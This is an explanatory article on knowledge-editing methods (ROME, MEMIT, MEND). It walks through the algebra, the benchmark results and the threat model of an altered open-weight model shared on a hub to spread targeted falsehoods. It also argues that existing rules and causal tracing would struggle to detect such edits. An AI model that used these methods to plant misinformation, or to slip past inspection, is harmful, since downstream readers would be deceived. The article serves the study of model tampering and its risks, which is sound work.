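# Inserting targeted falsehoods into open language models by editing their weights

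## What is knowledge editing, and why does it matter for openly shared models?

Knowledge editing is a set of techniques for changing a trained language model's answers about chosen facts while leaving its other behaviour as it was. The facts are usually simple, such as who holds an office or which city a building is in. Researchers developed these techniques because models make mistakes and go out of date, and retraining a large model to correct a few answers is very expensive. Two prominent methods from 2022, ROME and MEMIT, compute a small change to a few of the model's weight matrices and add it directly, with almost no training.

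That computation works the same way whether or not the new fact is true. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their trained parameters, run and alter them, and share the altered copy. People share these models on public sites called model hubs, such as Hugging Face. In 2023 the company Mithril Security uploaded an edited copy of the open-weight model GPT-J that gave the wrong name for the first man on the moon.

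### How a model turns a prompt into a word

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-J has about 6 billion of them, arranged in matrices. A model on a model hub is essentially a set of large files holding these numbers. What the model can state about Paris depends on many weights acting together, and no line in the files reads "Paris is the capital of France".

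Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers known as the token's hidden state. It then updates every hidden state layer by layer. For token *i* at layer *l*, the update is a sum:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The term *a* comes from attention, which draws in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, and *m* comes from the MLP layer, a small feed-forward network that processes each token's position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a likely token, appends it to the text and starts again. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) wrote the update this way for GPT-2 XL and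 similar models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the paper that introduced ROME. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same additive form for large language models in general.

The MLP layer is the part that ROME and MEMIT edit. Leaving out a normalisation step, it computes

$$m = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}\,h)$$

The first matrix, *W_in*, maps the hidden state to a new vector, and the function σ suppresses some of its entries. The second matrix, *W_out*, maps the result back to a vector the size of a hidden state. Researchers who study editing treat this second matrix as a lookup table. The vector that enters it is the key, which represents the subject (say, the Eiffel Tower), and the vector that comes out is the value, which encodes what the model recalls about that subject. Meng and colleagues found evidence that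 MLP layers in the middle of the network do much of this recall while the model processes the last token of the subject's name. Attention in later layers then carries the result to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

### One edited fact, four questions

Researchers write a fact as a triple (*s, r, o*) of subject, relation and object, so "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" becomes (Eiffel Tower, city, Paris). To test whether a model recalls the fact, they phrase the subject and relation as a prompt and check whether the model continues with the object. An edit replaces the object *o* with a new one, *o\**. On the ROME project's website, Meng and colleagues edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This section uses that edit to explain the four measures that most evaluations use.

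Suppose the edit trained the model to complete the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". Efficacy is how often an edited model gives the new answer to that same prompt. This is the easiest test, since a model could pass it by repeating one sentence. Generalisation is how often the model still gives the new answer when the prompt is rephrased. For example, it should also answer "Rome" when asked "Where do I have to go to see the Eiffel Tower?"

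Specificity means that an edit leaves other facts unchanged. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should still place the Louvre in Paris. If it now places every Parisian landmark in Rome, the edit has failed, even if it reliably places the tower there.

Portability is how often the new answer carries over to other names for the subject and to questions that depend on the edited fact. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. If it still answers "France" when asked for the country, the edit has only partly worked. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure in *Editing Large Language Models* because ordinary paraphrases change little more than wording. One of their edits changes the university that the engineer Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. The model should then place his student years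 in Ann Arbor rather than Dublin. Poor portability weakens a planted falsehood because a follow-up question can expose the contradiction.

Many papers use "reliability" for efficacy and "locality" for specificity, though *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026) still uses all four names given here.

Scoring methods also vary, which affects how much a high score means. Yao and colleagues count an edit as effective only if the new answer is the model's top prediction. The ROME paper's main test, a dataset called CounterFact, requires only that the new answer be more probable than the old one. If an edited model gave Rome a probability of 3% and Paris 2%, the edit would count as a success even if the model ranked another word above both.

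Specificity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, and they depend on which questions are asked. On CounterFact's questions about similar subjects, the unedited GPT-J scores 83.0%, so the 78.9% that Meng and colleagues report after ROME edits is a fall of about four points. They also warn that an older test set, zsRE, is not a sensitive measure of damage. It tests randomly chosen unrelated facts, but an edit is most likely to affect facts about similar subjects.

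Triples cover only a narrow part of what a model can express. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MEMIT, excludes mathematical, procedural, spatial and temporal knowledge. Triples also run in one direction, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

### Ways of changing the answer

The obvious way to change a model's answer is fine-tuning, or continuing its training on new examples, but fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit. In the CounterFact tests on GPT-J, plain fine-tuning of one layer reached 100% efficacy, but the model got nearly 90% of the questions about neighbouring subjects wrong. Limiting how far the weights could move protected answers about neighbouring subjects but cut generalisation to about 48%.

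In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced MEND, which trains small auxiliary networks to convert the weight change from one step of fine-tuning into a more targeted one. Training these networks takes less than a day on a single graphics processor, even for models with more than 10 billion parameters, and each later edit is very fast.

Another approach leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt, usually with a few worked examples. Researchers call this in-context knowledge editing (IKE). Research on it continues, and *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) proposes replacing the long editing prompt with a much shorter one. But the edit works only when the added text is in the prompt, so a person who downloads the weights does not receive it.

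Locate-and-edit methods find the layers that recall a fact, then compute a direct change to their weights. ROME changes one matrix in one MLP layer to alter one fact, while MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers and can alter thousands of facts at once. Both methods store the edit in the weight files, as do fine-tuning and MEND, so every copy of those files contains the edit.

Yao and colleagues compared these approaches on GPT-J under the same conditions, using zsRE and portability questions they added to it. The figures are percentages.

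| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Portability: other names for the subject | Portability: dependent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 54.7 | 49.2 | 37.2 | 73.0 | 1.3 |
| MEND | 98.2 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 42.5 | 11.3 |
| New fact in the prompt (IKE) | 100.0 | 99.9 | 59.2 | 88.8 | 55.4 |
| ROME | 99.2 | 94.9 | 99.2 | 37.4 | 50.9 |
| MEMIT | 99.2 | 87.2 | 99.6 | 27.7 | 52.7 |

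Among the methods that alter weights, ROME and MEMIT do best on questions whose answers depend on the edited fact, though they still miss nearly half. They do badly when the question uses another name for the subject, which is consistent with their writing to a key derived from the subject's name. Their specificity scores are close to perfect, but those scores come from zsRE, a test set that Meng and colleagues consider insensitive to damage.

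Locate-and-edit methods also need very few examples. In *Position*, a paper on the safety risks of editing, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimate that changing one fact takes thousands of examples with full fine-tuning, hundreds with most of its lighter variants, and one with ROME or MEMIT.

### What the methods are for, and what their inventors warned about

The stated purpose of knowledge editing is to maintain models. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a model trained in 2019 that still favours Theresa May over Boris Johnson as British prime minister. A good edit would correct that answer, including when the question is reworded as "Who is the UK PM?", without changing answers on unrelated topics such as football. The MEMIT paper mentions search models that need breaking news and companies that want a model to hold specific knowledge about their products. ROME's inventors,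 however, wanted to test whether they had understood where a model stores facts, and did not intend it as a practical method for large-scale model training.

Yet the standard way to test an editor is to insert falsehoods. CounterFact consists of 21,919 records built around false statements. Successfully inserting a fact to which the model already assigned a high probability would prove little, so researchers choose targets that start with a low probability. The published scores therefore measure fairly directly how well each method plants a false claim.

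The researchers who developed these editing methods recognised their potential for misuse. Meng and colleagues warn in the ROME paper that direct editing could add "malicious misinformation, bias, or other adversarial data" to a model, and in the MEMIT paper that their methods might "enable a malicious actor to insert false or damaging information into a model". Mitchell and colleagues had already noted that whoever maintains a deployed model could use an editor to build in hidden behaviours. All three warnings are brief, and none includes a way to detect the edits.

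### From developer to user

An open-weight model often passes through several hands. The developer trains it and uploads the weight files to a hub. Some people download the files and run them unchanged. Other people and companies, called downstream modifiers, alter the model, perhaps by fine-tuning it on legal or medical text, and may upload the result as a new model. Businesses build applications with both original and modified models. Many of the people who use these applications, or read what those users publish, never learn which model produced the text.

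An altered copy can enter circulation wherever people upload models. The developer's original files, the reference weights, stay unchanged, but other people may mistake the copy for the original or accept it as an improvement. Youssef and colleagues describe a malicious actor who publishes a model for summarising news, supposedly fine-tuned on a large news dataset. The model may really summarise better and still contain a few political falsehoods. Someone who alters a model can also give it a name close to the original's. According to Youssef and colleagues, hubs do not verify that an uploaded model results from the training its uploader describes. An employee with access to the weights could also tamper with a model before its release.

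The same paper rates how vulnerable each group along this chain is. Developers and fine-tuners rate low because they have the skill to choose trustworthy sources. People who run open-weight models themselves rate medium, and people who only see the output rate high. These ratings are the researchers' judgement, not measurements, but the reasoning for the high rating is sound because a reader of a news article has no model file to inspect.

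Youssef and colleagues accept that most lay users rely on proprietary services such as ChatGPT, whose owners control the weights, so an edited file on a hub would never reach them directly. They reply that journalists and privacy-conscious organisations often prefer models they can run themselves. A journalist who does so can pass an error on to a very large audience. This seems a plausible way for harm to spread, but the argument doesn't show how often anyone has used it.

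### Three kinds of rule

Policymakers could use several kinds of rule to try to catch altered models, and three are worth checking against what is known about edits. A compute rule imposes duties on anyone who uses more than a set amount of computation to train or modify a model. Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Such a rule works only if dangerous changes take a lot of computation.

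A benchmark rule requires a model to reach certain scores on standard tests before release, or to stay close to the original model's scores. It can catch a harmful change only if the change affects a score that someone measures. A disclosure rule requires people who modify a model to state what they changed, so it depends on their honesty. A stronger version also requires provenance, which is verifiable evidence of who made a model file and what was done to it.

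## How does a rank-one edit change a single fact?

ROME corrects its chosen matrix by adding a rank-one update, which is a column vector times a row vector. The row vector sets how strongly the change affects each subject, and the column vector sets what the layer adds to its output. Meng and colleagues used an experiment they call causal tracing to decide where to make the change.

### Tracing a fact through the network

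Causal tracing runs a model three times on the same prompt. In the clean run, GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) is given "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers store every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The noise obscures which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. In the restored run, they use the noisy input again but, at one chosen token and layer, replace the hidden state with the one from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

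If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored hidden state carried information that the prediction needed. The indirect effect measures how much probability it brings back:

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

The total effect of the noise is the clean probability minus the corrupted one. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer maps where the relevant information is.

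Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already predicted correctly. Noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from about 27% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a hidden state helped most at the end of the prompt in the last layers and at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. The first is unsurprising because the model's answer is computed from the final state there. At the subject's last token, restoring only the layer 15 hidden state recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed. In the Space Needle prompt, the model has not yet processed the words "is in downtown" at that token, because each token draws only on itself and earlier ones. The model therefore seems to retrieve facts about the subject before it processes which one the prompt asks for.

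A hidden state combines contributions from attention and MLP layers, so the researchers also restored the outputs of each separately. Restoring the output of one MLP layer had almost no effect. When they restored ten neighbouring layers together, the effect at the subject's last token peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention layers. In a further test, they restored a hidden state in a low layer but held the later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. The restored state then lost its effect. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead did not remove the effect. These results are the main evidence that the middle MLP layers recall the fact.

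The evidence points to a region of the network more than a precise spot, and the region shifts. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", not at the end of the name. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) traced the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is to layer 16, 12 or 20 of GPT-2 XL, depending on the prompt's wording. Further training can also move the layer where the effect peaks. In *Moir* (2026), it moved from layer 8 to layer 14 of a Qwen3 model after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact, and tested this by writing new facts into just one of them, layer 18 in GPT-2 XL.

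### Step one: the key

Take the edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. ROME takes the key from the last token of "Eiffel Tower". The key varies somewhat with the words that come before, and an edit fitted to one context might fail in another. ROME therefore places short random passages *x_j* before the subject *s* and averages the resulting keys:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

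Skipping the random passages lowered ROME's overall score on GPT-2 XL from 89.2 to 86.1. That score is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and specificity.

### Step two: the value

The next step is to find an output vector that makes the model say "Rome". The weights stay fixed here. ROME substitutes a trial vector *z* for the MLP layer's output at the subject's last token and adjusts *z* by gradient descent, the same basic procedure that trains whole models. The vector that gives the lowest loss becomes *v\**:

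$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \; + \; \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

In the first term, *p* is the edit prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". This term falls as "Rome" becomes more probable. The second term uses a different prompt, *p′*, of the form "Eiffel Tower is a". The KL divergence measures how far *z* moves the model's predictions from its original ones, and λ sets how heavily this counts.

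Without the second term, a vector could make "Rome" very likely while losing the information that the Eiffel Tower is a tower. Meng and colleagues call this loss essence drift. The second term reduces it but doesn't eliminate it. After they edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. GPT-J still described it as a game after the same edit.

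This search is the only part of the edit that resembles training. In GPT-J, it adjusts just 4,096 numbers, the length of one hidden state.

### Step three: the insertion

ROME now needs a matrix that returns *v\** when it receives *k\**, and that otherwise behaves as much like the old matrix *W* as possible. Suppose the layer already stores many pairs. Put their keys side by side as the columns of a matrix *K* and their values as the columns of *V*. The new matrix Ŵ should solve

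$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The solution takes a few lines of algebra. If *W* was already the best fit to the stored pairs, it satisfies the usual condition for a least-squares fit, *WKKᵀ* = *VKᵀ*. The extra constraint brings in a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, and the condition for the new matrix becomes

$$\hat{W}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

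Subtracting the old condition from the new one cancels *VKᵀ*. This is convenient, because nobody has a list of everything the layer stores. Writing *C* for *KKᵀ* leaves

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the target output and the old matrix's output. The denominator scales the correction so that Ŵ*k\** equals *v\**.

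The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that the trained matrix is a perfect least-squares fit. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, reached the same formula without that assumption. They modelled ordinary keys as random vectors with spread described by *C*, and showed that ROME's correction adds the least total variance to the layer's output of any rank-one change that meets the constraint. *EngramEdit* (2026) still describes ROME as matching the target exactly while minimising the error on what the layer already stores.

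### What C does

The effect of the correction on any other key *k* follows directly from the formula:

$$(\hat{W} - W)\,k = \Lambda \cdot \big[(C^{-1}k_*)^T k\big]$$

The part in square brackets is a single number that measures how much *k* overlaps with the edited key. Every subject's output therefore moves along the same direction, Λ, by a distance that depends on this number. The output at this layer doesn't change if the subject's key has no overlap, and it moves some way towards Rome if the key resembles the Eiffel Tower's.

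*C* determines how much each direction counts toward this overlap. Meng and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 keys recorded while the model processes Wikipedia articles, using all kinds of tokens, not only subject names. In directions where ordinary keys are often large, *C* is large and its inverse is small, so the correction puts little of the change there and more into directions that ordinary text rarely uses.

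A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose a layer has stored five keys, four equal to (1, 0) and one equal to (0, 1), and *W* is the identity matrix, which returns each key unchanged. Then *C* is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. The edit should change the output for the key (1, 1) from (1, 1) to (1, 3).

Here *C*⁻¹*k\** is (0.25, 1), and its product with *k\** is 1.25. The gap between the wanted and current outputs is (0, 2), so Λ is (0, 2) divided by 1.25, or (0, 1.6). The new matrix is

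$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.4&2.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The edited matrix returns (1, 3) for the key (1, 1), as required. The output for the common key (1, 0) moves by 0.4, and the output for the rare key (0, 1) moves by 1.6. If *C* were the identity, both would move by 1. Over all five stored keys, the total squared error is 3.2 with the real *C* and 5 with the identity. Using the real *C* therefore changes outputs less for keys that are common in the Wikipedia sample and more for keys that are rare in it.

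In GPT-J the matrix has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, or about 67 million entries, which is roughly 1% of the model's parameters. The edit leaves the other 99% unchanged. The correction generally changes almost every entry of the matrix, but 4,096 + 16,384 = 20,480 numbers are enough to define it, because each of its rows is a multiple of the same row vector.

A single edit can also go badly wrong if the denominator of Λ is close to zero, because the correction then becomes very large. When Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. The denominator and the size of the correction were both about a thousand times outside their normal ranges. Such failures are rare, and earlier work had linked them to subjects that consist of one token at the start of the prompt. An edit to Germany,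 also a single token but in the middle of its prompt, did not cause this damage. A later variant called R-ROME uses the averaged key throughout the formula to make edits more stable.

### What a single edit achieves

The records in CounterFact show fairly well what an edit has to do. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It contains a prompt for the edit, two rephrasings, and ten prompts about other organisations based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. The researchers chose these organisations because they share the original answer and probably have similar keys. The record also has prompts for free writing, for example about restaurants near the headquarters, where the model has to use the new location without being asked for it directly.

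The table below shows GPT-J's results on 2,000 of these records. The first three columns are percentages of prompts. The last is the new answer's probability minus the old answer's, averaged over rephrased prompts, in percentage points.

| Method | New answer preferred, edit prompt | New answer preferred, rephrased | Old answer still preferred, neighbours | Lead of new answer, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
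| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | −7.4 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 71.0 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 30.4 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 11.0 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 74.1 |

ROME is the only method here that scores well in every column. The last column shows that its lead is typically wide, so its high scores don't depend on narrow wins. The unedited model already prefers the false answer in 16.3% of cases, so ROME's gain on the edit prompt is about 84 percentage points.

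Meng and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to compare passages about 50 inserted facts. GPT-2 XL wrote the passages before any edit, after a ROME edit or after the limited form of fine-tuning. The volunteers were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the inserted fact. For example, after an edit that made the ice hockey player Marián Hossa a baseball player, the model wrote that Hossa lacked a good fastball. The volunteers also found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, a difference that did not show up in the automatic fluency score. Because they knew the facts were made up, the study did not test whether an unsuspecting reader would believe the text.

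The neighbour score covers only a narrow kind of side effect. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) examines wider ones in a two-layer transformer trained on 2,048 invented entities arranged in circles. The facts were relations such as "two steps clockwise". An edit that moved an answer by one step lowered accuracy on relations it was supposed to preserve by about 2 points, while moving it by two steps lowered accuracy by about 67. The model's internal representations had mirrored the circles, but they lost that structure as accuracy fell. Facts in this model depend on each other far more tightly than most facts in GPT-J do, so the size of the damage probably does not carry over. But the experiment gives a reason to expect that a falsehood far from the truth does more harm to related knowledge than one close to it.

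### Why fine-tuning did worse

Plain fine-tuning had the same target and even the same type of matrix to work on, yet it spoiled most of the answers about neighbours. The algebra suggests a reason. For one training sentence, the gradient of the loss with respect to *W* is

$$\sum_i g_i\,k_i^T$$

where *i* runs over the tokens in the prompt, *k_i* is the key at each token and *g_i* is the gradient at the layer's output there. So fine-tuning changes what the layer returns for "is in the city of" as well as for "Eiffel Tower", and those words appear in questions about every other landmark too. Nothing in its objective penalises this. It also follows the raw keys, without the correction that *C*⁻¹ provides, so common directions get no special protection. The optimiser that Meng and colleagues used rescales these gradients, but it does not remove either problem.

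Limiting how far each weight can move protects neighbouring facts, but the new fact stays tied to the wording of the training sentence. Editing attention weights in a late layer of GPT-2 XL had a similar result. The edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but when asked what the tower was, it described it as a symbol of France. After a ROME edit, it described the tower as the symbol of Rome.

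The comparison covers only fine-tuning on a single sentence. Fine-tuning on many varied examples of the same falsehood would presumably generalise better, but would require collecting those examples and doing more training.

### Edits work in one direction

The correction depends on overlap with the subject's key, so it has its full effect only when the subject's name is in the text. The LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome?* gives examples, mostly from GPT-2. After the Eiffel Tower edit, the model completed "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum". When the prompt said Paris instead of Rome, it still answered "Eiffel Tower". The edit had no influence until the model had written that name, and in one case the model then continued with "It's in Rome."

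For the same reason, an edit often doesn't carry over to descriptions or translations of its subject. After an edit that made French Jeff Bezos's mother tongue, the model answered French whenever his name was in the prompt, but Spanish when the prompt said "the founder of Amazon". An edit to where cheese comes from didn't change the answer for "fromage", although it sometimes changed the answers for particular cheeses, such as cheddar, whose keys are presumably similar to the key for "cheese". These results come from individual prompts and varied with the wording, but they fit ROME's low portability score for other names in the comparison by Yao and colleagues.

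The edit can also change unrelated completions when the edited subject's name appears in the prompt. After an edit that placed the Louvre in Rome, a model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". Later layers seem to pick up the planted value from the word "Louvre".

### Is the fact really stored where the edit goes?

Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. It worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, much as tracing had indicated. They took this as confirmation that those layers store facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues pointed out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that this comparison averages over many facts. If an edit works by changing a fact where it is stored, then edits to each individual fact should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact.

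They tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit in this model, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then edited each fact at nine different layers and scored each edit by how much of the possible rise in the false answer's probability it achieved. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%.

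These percentages are hard to interpret because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. This left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of what the choice of layer explains may be failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with rephrased prompts, neighbour prompts, GPT-2 XL and a second method of locating facts. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where knowing the location ought to help most. Across all these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

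An edit can succeed in a layer where tracing does not find the fact. To explain this, Hase and colleagues suggested that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Makelov and colleagues proposed a mechanism. GPT-J's matrix takes in 16,384 numbers and returns 4,096, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of a key have no effect on the original output. Keys for different subjects can still differ along those dimensions. A rank-one edit can make the output depend on those differences, and the layer then supplies an answer that it never supplied before. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's edits by changing keys along a single direction. When they removed the part of that direction that has no effect on the original matrix's output, the imitation stopped working almost entirely. ROME normally edits a layer just below these,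 so the result does not directly show what happens in that layer.

A test of a single fact by Benz and colleagues also suggests that an edit overrides the old recall process without rewriting it. Unedited GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and the first sign of this answer appears among the model's top ten candidates at layer 39. After they edited layer 17 to make the answer "Germany", "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. If the edit had replaced one stored birthplace with another, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one.

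More recent experiments show that the relationship between tracing and editing success depends on the model. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers with higher tracing effects gave better edits in models that process speech. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing and editing success across layers was 0.98 in one such model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream. Even a strong correlation across layers doesn't answer Hase and colleagues' objection that tracing an individual fact does not show where to edit it.

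An editor may not need to trace individual facts. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) compared editing every fact at one fixed layer with editing each fact at its own best layer, found by trying them all. With R-ROME on CounterFact, the fixed layer reached 98.7% of the maximum score in GPT-2 XL and at least 99.9% in LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. On WikiBio, a harder test set, the fixed layer scored 83% in GPT-2 XL and 85% in Gemma3-12B, while layers chosen by causal tracing scored 69% and 68%.

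The dispute does not affect the method, because the formula for the correction makes no assumption about where the old fact was. Hase and colleagues also accept two of tracing's broader findings, that the last token of the subject matters most and that MLP layers are better places to edit than attention. But changing a fact by editing a layer does not prove that the layer stored it. The original fact may well remain elsewhere in the weights, which is consistent with the edited model still naming the Eiffel Tower as the famous tower in Paris. A planted falsehood can work from almost any layer, so tracing the true fact would not help an inspector choose which matrix to check.

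## How do mass-editing methods change thousands of facts?

ROME can edit a second fact by running again on the matrix it has already changed, but each new correction disturbs the outputs that earlier ones set. MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published later in 2022, computes a single correction for a whole list of facts. It finds the best compromise between fitting the new facts and preserving everything the layer already stores, whereas ROME requires the layer to return exactly the target output.

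### One correction for a whole list

MEMIT treats a layer as a lookup table, just as ROME does. Let *K₀* and *V₀* hold the keys and values the layer already stores, and let *K₁* and *V₁* hold the keys and target values of the new facts, with one column per fact. The correction Δ should make the total squared error over old and new pairs as small as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2 + \|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2$$

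Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(W+\Delta)(K_0K_0^T + K_1K_1^T) = V_0K_0^T + V_1K_1^T$$

The derivation again assumes that *W* was already the best fit to the stored pairs, so *WK₀K₀ᵀ* = *V₀K₀ᵀ*. Subtracting this removes the unknown *V₀*. Writing *C₀* for *K₀K₀ᵀ* and *R* for *V₁* − *WK₁*, the gap between the target outputs and the current ones, leaves

$$\Delta = RK_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

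The product *RK₁ᵀ* multiplies each fact's gap, as a column, by its key, as a row, and adds up the results. The inverse then shrinks the change in directions that many keys share, whether those keys belong to old facts or to other facts on the list. Because the inverse includes the keys of all the facts on the list, each edit in a batch is adjusted for the others.

Like ROME, MEMIT estimates *C₀* from sampled text, but it multiplies the average of *kkᵀ* by a factor λ. A typical λ is 15,000, which in effect gives the old knowledge the weight of 15,000 ordinary keys. With a larger λ, the edit preserves old facts better but fits new ones less closely.

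In the two-dimensional example used for ROME, the edit had to change the output for the key (1, 1) from (1, 1) to (1, 3), and ROME hit the target exactly. MEMIT's formula, with the same *C*, falls short of the target at (1, 2.11) but changes the other outputs less. The output for the common key moves by 0.22 instead of 0.4, and the output for the rare key by 0.89 instead of 1.6. For a single fact in a single layer, MEMIT's correction always points in the same direction as ROME's but is shorter.

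An editing method can easily fit one fact exactly. With thousands of facts, some keys will be nearly parallel but have different targets, and matching every target exactly would require very large changes to the matrix. Least squares allows many small errors instead. These errors often don't change the output, because the model gives the planted answer whenever that answer is the most probable one.

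### Six layers share the change

MEMIT also spreads each change across several layers. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, where causal tracing found that the MLPs play an important role. For each fact, it first uses gradient descent to find a hidden state for the subject's last token at layer 8 that makes the model give the new answer. The edits to the six layers must together produce the difference between this state and the current one.

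MEMIT edits the layers in order, from lowest to highest. The change to layer 3 is designed to close a sixth of the gap, the change to layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and so on up to layer 8, where the change is designed to close all that remains. Changing one layer alters the keys that reach the next, so MEMIT runs the model again after each edit and recomputes the keys and the gap. Meng and colleagues spread the change across layers because earlier work had found that edits are more robust when the weights move less.

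The six matrices contain about 400 million numbers, roughly 7% of GPT-J's parameters. Shorter lists of facts produce simpler changes. Ten facts produce a correction of rank at most ten in each matrix, but beyond 4,096 facts the length of the list no longer limits the rank, because each matrix has only 4,096 rows.

### Ten thousand false statements in GPT-J

Meng and colleagues used each of four methods to insert 10,000 CounterFact falsehoods into GPT-J. The first three columns are percentages measured with CounterFact's looser test. The fluency score falls when text becomes repetitive.

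| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618.4 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 |

MEMIT inserted almost all of the falsehoods and left the model fluent, but specificity fell by about ten points. It did nearly as well in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, where efficacy was 97.2% and specificity fell from 81.6% to 70.8%. Fine-tuning also inserted the answers but ruined the model's writing, and MEND's edits had almost no effect at this scale.

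ROME's three scores near 50% are about what chance would give, since each test compares the probabilities of two answers. A separate score for how closely the model's text about a subject resembles a reference text fell from 29.4 to 3.3, so the model was badly damaged. ROME had performed well up to 10 edits and began to degrade at 32. With short lists of edits, it generalised slightly better than MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues attributed to ROME's exact constraint.

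This comparison varies both the method and how the edits were applied, because MEMIT edited all the facts in one batch while ROME edited them one after another. Later work shows that much of the difference in results comes from how the edits were applied.

The specificity score uses neighbour prompts about other subjects, so it doesn't measure side effects on the edited subject itself. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, asked MEMIT-edited Llama, Mistral and Qwen models about a different property of the same subject. The models still favoured the planted answer over the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might also favour "Rome" when asked who designed it. For other subjects with the same relation as the edited fact, the figure was 18% to 21%.

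### Why repeated editing breaks a model

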